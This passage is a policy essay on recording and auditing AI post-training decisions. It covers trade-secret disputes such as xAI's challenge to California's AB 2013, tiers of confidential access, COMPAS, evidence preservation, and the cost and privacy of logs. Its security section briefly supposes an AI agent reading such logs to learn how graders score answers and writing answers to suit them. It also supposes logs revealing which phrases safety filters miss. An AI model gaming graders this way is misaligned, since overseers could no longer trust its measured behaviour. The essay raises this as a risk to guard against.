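| Testers' objections | Usually little | They may be embarrassing, but that doesn't make them trade secrets |

An auditor can often find a decision's owner from the first row alone. But to confirm that the decision caused a behavior, she may need the mixture and the weights, which are among the records a developer has most reason to protect.

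Open projects such as Olmo 3 publish their whole recipes, so secrecy isn't essential to building a good model, though a leading developer's recipe may still be valuable to its rivals. Employees who change jobs also take what they remember of a recipe with them. xAI sued OpenAI for allegedly poaching staff to obtain xAI's secrets, and in June 2026 a federal judge dismissed the suit for the second time. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), the judge held that asking new hires about their past work is not the same as encouraging theft. A developer has more control over an auditor than over a former employee, since it can decide which files the auditor opens and log each one.

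### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint's description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The next day the company posted a brief summary that, it said, revealed no secrets.

xAI made three constitutional claims. It argued that forced publication would take its property without compensation and would compel it to speak. It also called the law too vague, partly because developers couldn't tell whether a "high-level summary" meant 100 words or 100 pages.

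On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continued. He let xAI sue because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against the company, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). But he found the property claim too abstract. xAI had argued that datasets can give a company an advantage, but had not alleged that its own were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. He wrote that the company relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). He accepted that details about datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets, as Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) notes. A company can't prove that it has a secret without describing it, but courts can let it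 file the description under seal.

Bernal was also unpersuaded that the law was vague, and pointed out that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint.

The speech claim came closest to succeeding. xAI wanted the judge to apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. He decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help people choose between products, and applied an intermediate test. Under that test, a law must directly advance a substantial public interest and require no more than necessary. He rejected the argument that consumers could learn nothing useful from the summaries, but he had too little evidence to decide whether the law required too much. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes his conclusion that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", which falls short of the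 likelihood needed for an injunction.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Its May brief called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied in July that the summaries were "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). A week later, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and 28 scholars and civil society groups filed a brief in California's support, comparing the summary to an ingredient label. They pointed out that developers don't have to hand over datasets, algorithms or source code. The Knight Institute, which also backed the state, argued in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that the law did not appear to place an undue burden on xAI's speech.

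The judges heard the appeal on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The court had not published a decision by November 28. The lower court has paused its proceedings, but developers still have to post their summaries.

xAI told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. That depends on the detail. "Public internet data" would tell a rival nothing, but it wouldn't tell a consumer much either. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted general summaries without suing. If California accepts those as sufficient, xAI will struggle to show that the law forces it to reveal anything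 valuable.

The court's reasons could matter more than who wins. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry a broad ruling on speech could threaten California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and many other disclosure laws. A ruling for xAI on property or vagueness would probably do less damage to them. The judges could also treat parts of a law differently, as the Ninth Circuit did with California's climate rules in November. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the court let the state require companies to disclose their own emissions but paused the rules on indirect emissions and financial risk.

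### Confidential access

The dispute over AB 2013 concerns what developers must tell the public. xAI complains that the law gives it no way to mark information as confidential, and it cites court orders that protected training data during lawsuits. Regulators could still read records in confidence if xAI won on those grounds, and xAI wouldn't have to show anyone its reward weights if it lost. Bernal also distinguished AB 2013 from laws that require companies to report to a government agency.

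In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld Oregon's requirement that drugmakers report certain price increases of 10% or more and describe the factors behind them. The state posts the reports but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires their release. The court rejected the argument that releasing a trade secret under this exception would always be an unconstitutional taking. The ruling is encouraging for decision records because Oregon also requires companies to explain their decisions.

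The ruling may not last. One of the three judges would have struck down the duty to explain price increases, and drugmakers have asked the Supreme Court to take the case. They argue in their petition, PhRMA (2026), that publication at an agency's discretion would destroy the value of their secrets. In June 2026 the justices asked the federal government for its opinion, according to Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*.

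Oregon's experience also shows how freely companies may claim secrecy. By May 2020, drugmakers had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports, an average of more than four per report. As of the ruling, the state had never released information that a company had claimed as a trade secret. Many of the claims may be justified, but companies risk little by adding more. A regulator could ask developers to give a reason and an expiry date for each redaction, and could have an independent reader check a sample.

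Our developer could offer different readers different levels of access.

| Access | What the reader sees | Cost | Risk of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Spec, prompts and broad data sources | Low | Rivals will read it |
| Regulator | Reasons for important decisions | Moderate | A breach or a public-records request could expose them |
| Auditor under confidentiality | Decision records with names | High | The auditor may also work for rivals |
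| On-site reading | Mixtures, guidelines and failed trials | High | Low, since readers can't take copies |
| Court protective order | Whatever the judge considers relevant | Very high | Low at first, but some evidence may become public at trial |
| Hash now, contents later | Only a hash until an agreed date or event | Very low | Almost none before the record is opened |

Limiting the number of readers reduces the risk of a leak. If each reader had a 1% chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with five readers and 40% with 50.

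On-site reading has a precedent in copyright cases against OpenAI, where authors' lawyers were allowed to inspect training data on a secured computer without internet access. It protects a 200-page set of rater guidelines better than three reward weights, which anyone could memorize. For the weights, the auditor could first use the developer's software to check whether a weight had changed and in which direction, and see the exact values only if the result mattered.

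A court can order a company to disclose its records but can't easily tell whether the disclosure is complete. In a copyright case against Meta, the company listed nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training data. According to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, the judge said the idea that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me". A dated manifest of training data could settle such a question quickly.

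Publishing records after a delay protects trade secrets because training recipes lose value over time. Our developer could publish the hash of a launch record today and the record itself three years later, when the reward weights would probably be of little use to anyone else. Journalists and researchers could then check the record against the hash to confirm that nobody had rewritten it. Since the public would have to wait for the record, an auditor should still have access from the start.

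### Secret weights in criminal cases

Secrecy also makes it harder for people to challenge a system's results. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. A judge had looked at Eric Loomis's scores before sentencing him to six years in prison. The program's maker treated its method as a trade secret, so Loomis couldn't find out how the program had weighed the information about him.

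The court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers used in his assessment and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It also required that COMPAS scores in future cases come with written warnings to the judge, including one that the scoring method is secret. Such a warning may make a judge more careful, but it doesn't help a defendant find an error.

Rebecca Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that companies should have no special privilege to withhold trade secrets in criminal cases. Defendants are not business rivals, and courts can already order them and their lawyers to keep what they see confidential. She describes how a New York parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez after he received a high COMPAS risk score. He found a mistake in one of the answers behind the score, but without knowing how COMPAS weighted its inputs, he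 couldn't show how much the mistake mattered. An auditor who knows that a developer added a user-approval reward, but not its weight, faces a similar problem.

Access to a company's files should depend partly on the harm. A prisoner's liberty is a stronger reason to open them than a complaint that an assistant praises recipes, and a criminal defendant has constitutional rights that a customer doesn't. The complaint about recipes might justify showing an auditor the approval record, while a death could justify showing a court the entire post-training method under a protective order.

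### Records that become evidence

Lawsuits give companies a different reason to avoid keeping records. Our developer recorded at launch that two testers objected to the flattery and that the launch manager overruled them. If a user later sues over harm from that flattery, his lawyer will want to show the jury that record. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents rely on revisions to the Model Spec that OpenAI published. A developer that follows such a case may publish less, record vaguer reasons or discuss disagreements by phone to avoid leaving a written record.

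Google's handling of its internal chats shows that this concern is realistic. Many chats were deleted after 24 hours by default, and the company left it largely to employees to save any that might matter in a lawsuit. In March 2023, in a case over Google's app store, Judge James Donato found that Google had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them. Jurors were told they could assume the missing chats were unfavorable to Google. They decided against the company that December, though nobody can tell how much the missing chats influenced the verdict.

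In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google in a case about its search engine and criticized the lengths to which the company went to "avoid creating a paper trail for regulators and litigants". He did not penalize Google for failing to keep chats, because they would not have changed his decision on liability.

AI developers have faced similar accusations. News publishers suing OpenAI over copyright accused it of destroying ChatGPT conversations that could have been evidence. OpenAI denied wrongdoing and said that keeping everything would conflict with its privacy promises to users. In May 2025 a judge ordered it to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and that obligation ended in September. The order shows that the court thought the conversations might be relevant, but it is not a finding that OpenAI destroyed evidence.

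Legislators could require developers to keep their records for a set period, but a developer could comply by writing very little down. The law would also have to require an entry for each decision of a specified kind.

Courts can also draw conclusions against a company that fails to keep or produce evidence. In US federal courts, a judge can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic files were unfavorable to a company if it had a duty to keep them and intended to deprive the other side of them. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, lets courts presume that a product is defective if its maker fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. Neither rule clearly covers a conversation that nobody recorded. A stronger rule would make a developer prove that a decision was reasonable if a legally required record of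 it is missing.

Legal protection for candid records, known as a safe harbor, would directly address the fear of liability. US law already bars the use of National Transportation Safety Board accident reports as evidence in damages suits, although plaintiffs can still prove the same facts in other ways. A similar rule could protect the analysis that our auditor writes after an incident but leave the original launch record available to the court. Much wider protection would give companies a reason to put ordinary business decisions in protected documents. The US government accused Google of something similar, saying that employees copied lawyers on routine messages so that the company could withhold them.

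Good records also help careful companies. In the worked example, the head of training data had tested her tutoring conversations and found no rise in praise. With a dated record of that test, her employer could show a court that she took reasonable care, instead of relying on her word alone.

### Security, cost and privacy

A detailed log would help an attacker as well as an auditor. It could reveal which safety tests a developer had skipped or which phrases its filters missed. An AI agent that read it might learn how graders score answers and write answers to suit them. The log therefore shouldn't contain all of this material. Our developer could store each entry's date, owner and hash in the log but keep the sensitive files in their original locations, each with its own access controls. xAI says it already limits access to its datasets by role and time, and similar limits could apply to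 auditors and agents.

Recordkeeping and audits are harder for a small company to absorb. Suppose a developer with five employees makes 60 changes a month. If 55 are routine and take three minutes each to record, and the other five take an hour each, recording them all takes 7.75 hours, or about 1% of the team's working time. An outside audit is a heavier burden. A $100,000 audit would take 5% of a small developer's $2 million annual revenue, but only 0.001% of a large developer's $10 billion.

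Small companies could therefore keep the same basic log but have outside audits only after a serious complaint, or when their models reach a certain level of risk. If they bought a model, they would need to record only their own changes to it. Exempting small companies completely would be a mistake, since a five-person team can build a product that millions of people use. AB 2013 has no exemption for small companies, though the public summary it requires is much cheaper to produce than an audit.

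Raters have more to lose from disclosure than most employees do. They may have judged violent or sexual material, and an auditor who studies their disagreements may need to know their age or where they live. In a small group, those details can identify someone even without a name. The developer or its vendor could give each rater a code and store the list of names separately. Auditors would start with totals for large groups and ask for individual details only when the totals weren't enough.

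An unchangeable log can also conflict with privacy laws that give people the right to have their data deleted. A developer can avoid most of this conflict by storing personal details outside the log. If the developer deletes a rater's name and the random number used to hash it, the hash left in the log no longer identifies anyone in practice, and the rest of the chain can still be verified.

### Blame and delay

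Naming people in the records can lead a company to blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way a human operator can take the blame when an automated system fails. An engineer who typed a reward weight could likewise take the blame for the manager who asked for it. After Grok's prompt edit in February 2025, for instance, the public learned more about the employee who made it than about whoever was in charge of reviews.

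Separate fields for the implementer, the approver and the owner protect junior staff better than anonymous records, because a company can still choose whom to blame when there is no record of who gave the instruction. If an auditor finds that most owners are junior engineers who couldn't have refused or reversed the decisions, the company has recorded the wrong people as owners. Confidential reporting of honest mistakes would also help, as it does in aviation. The public rarely needs the name of anyone below senior management, so the company can leave most names out of published reports.

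The last objection is that paperwork delays urgent repairs. If an assistant gives 100,000 harmful answers an hour, a rule that holds up a fix for two hours allows 200,000 more. Letting staff make emergency edits first and review them afterwards avoids that delay, but routine changes may still slow down. If each one needs three signatures, engineers may stop making small improvements or combine several in one release, which would make behavior harder to trace later. For most changes, one approver and a sentence of explanation should be enough.

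Records can also save time after something goes wrong. With a list of every active change and experiment, and the users each one affected, Anthropic's engineers could have learned sooner why their own copies of Claude Code behaved differently from their customers', although the list alone would not have identified the caching bug.
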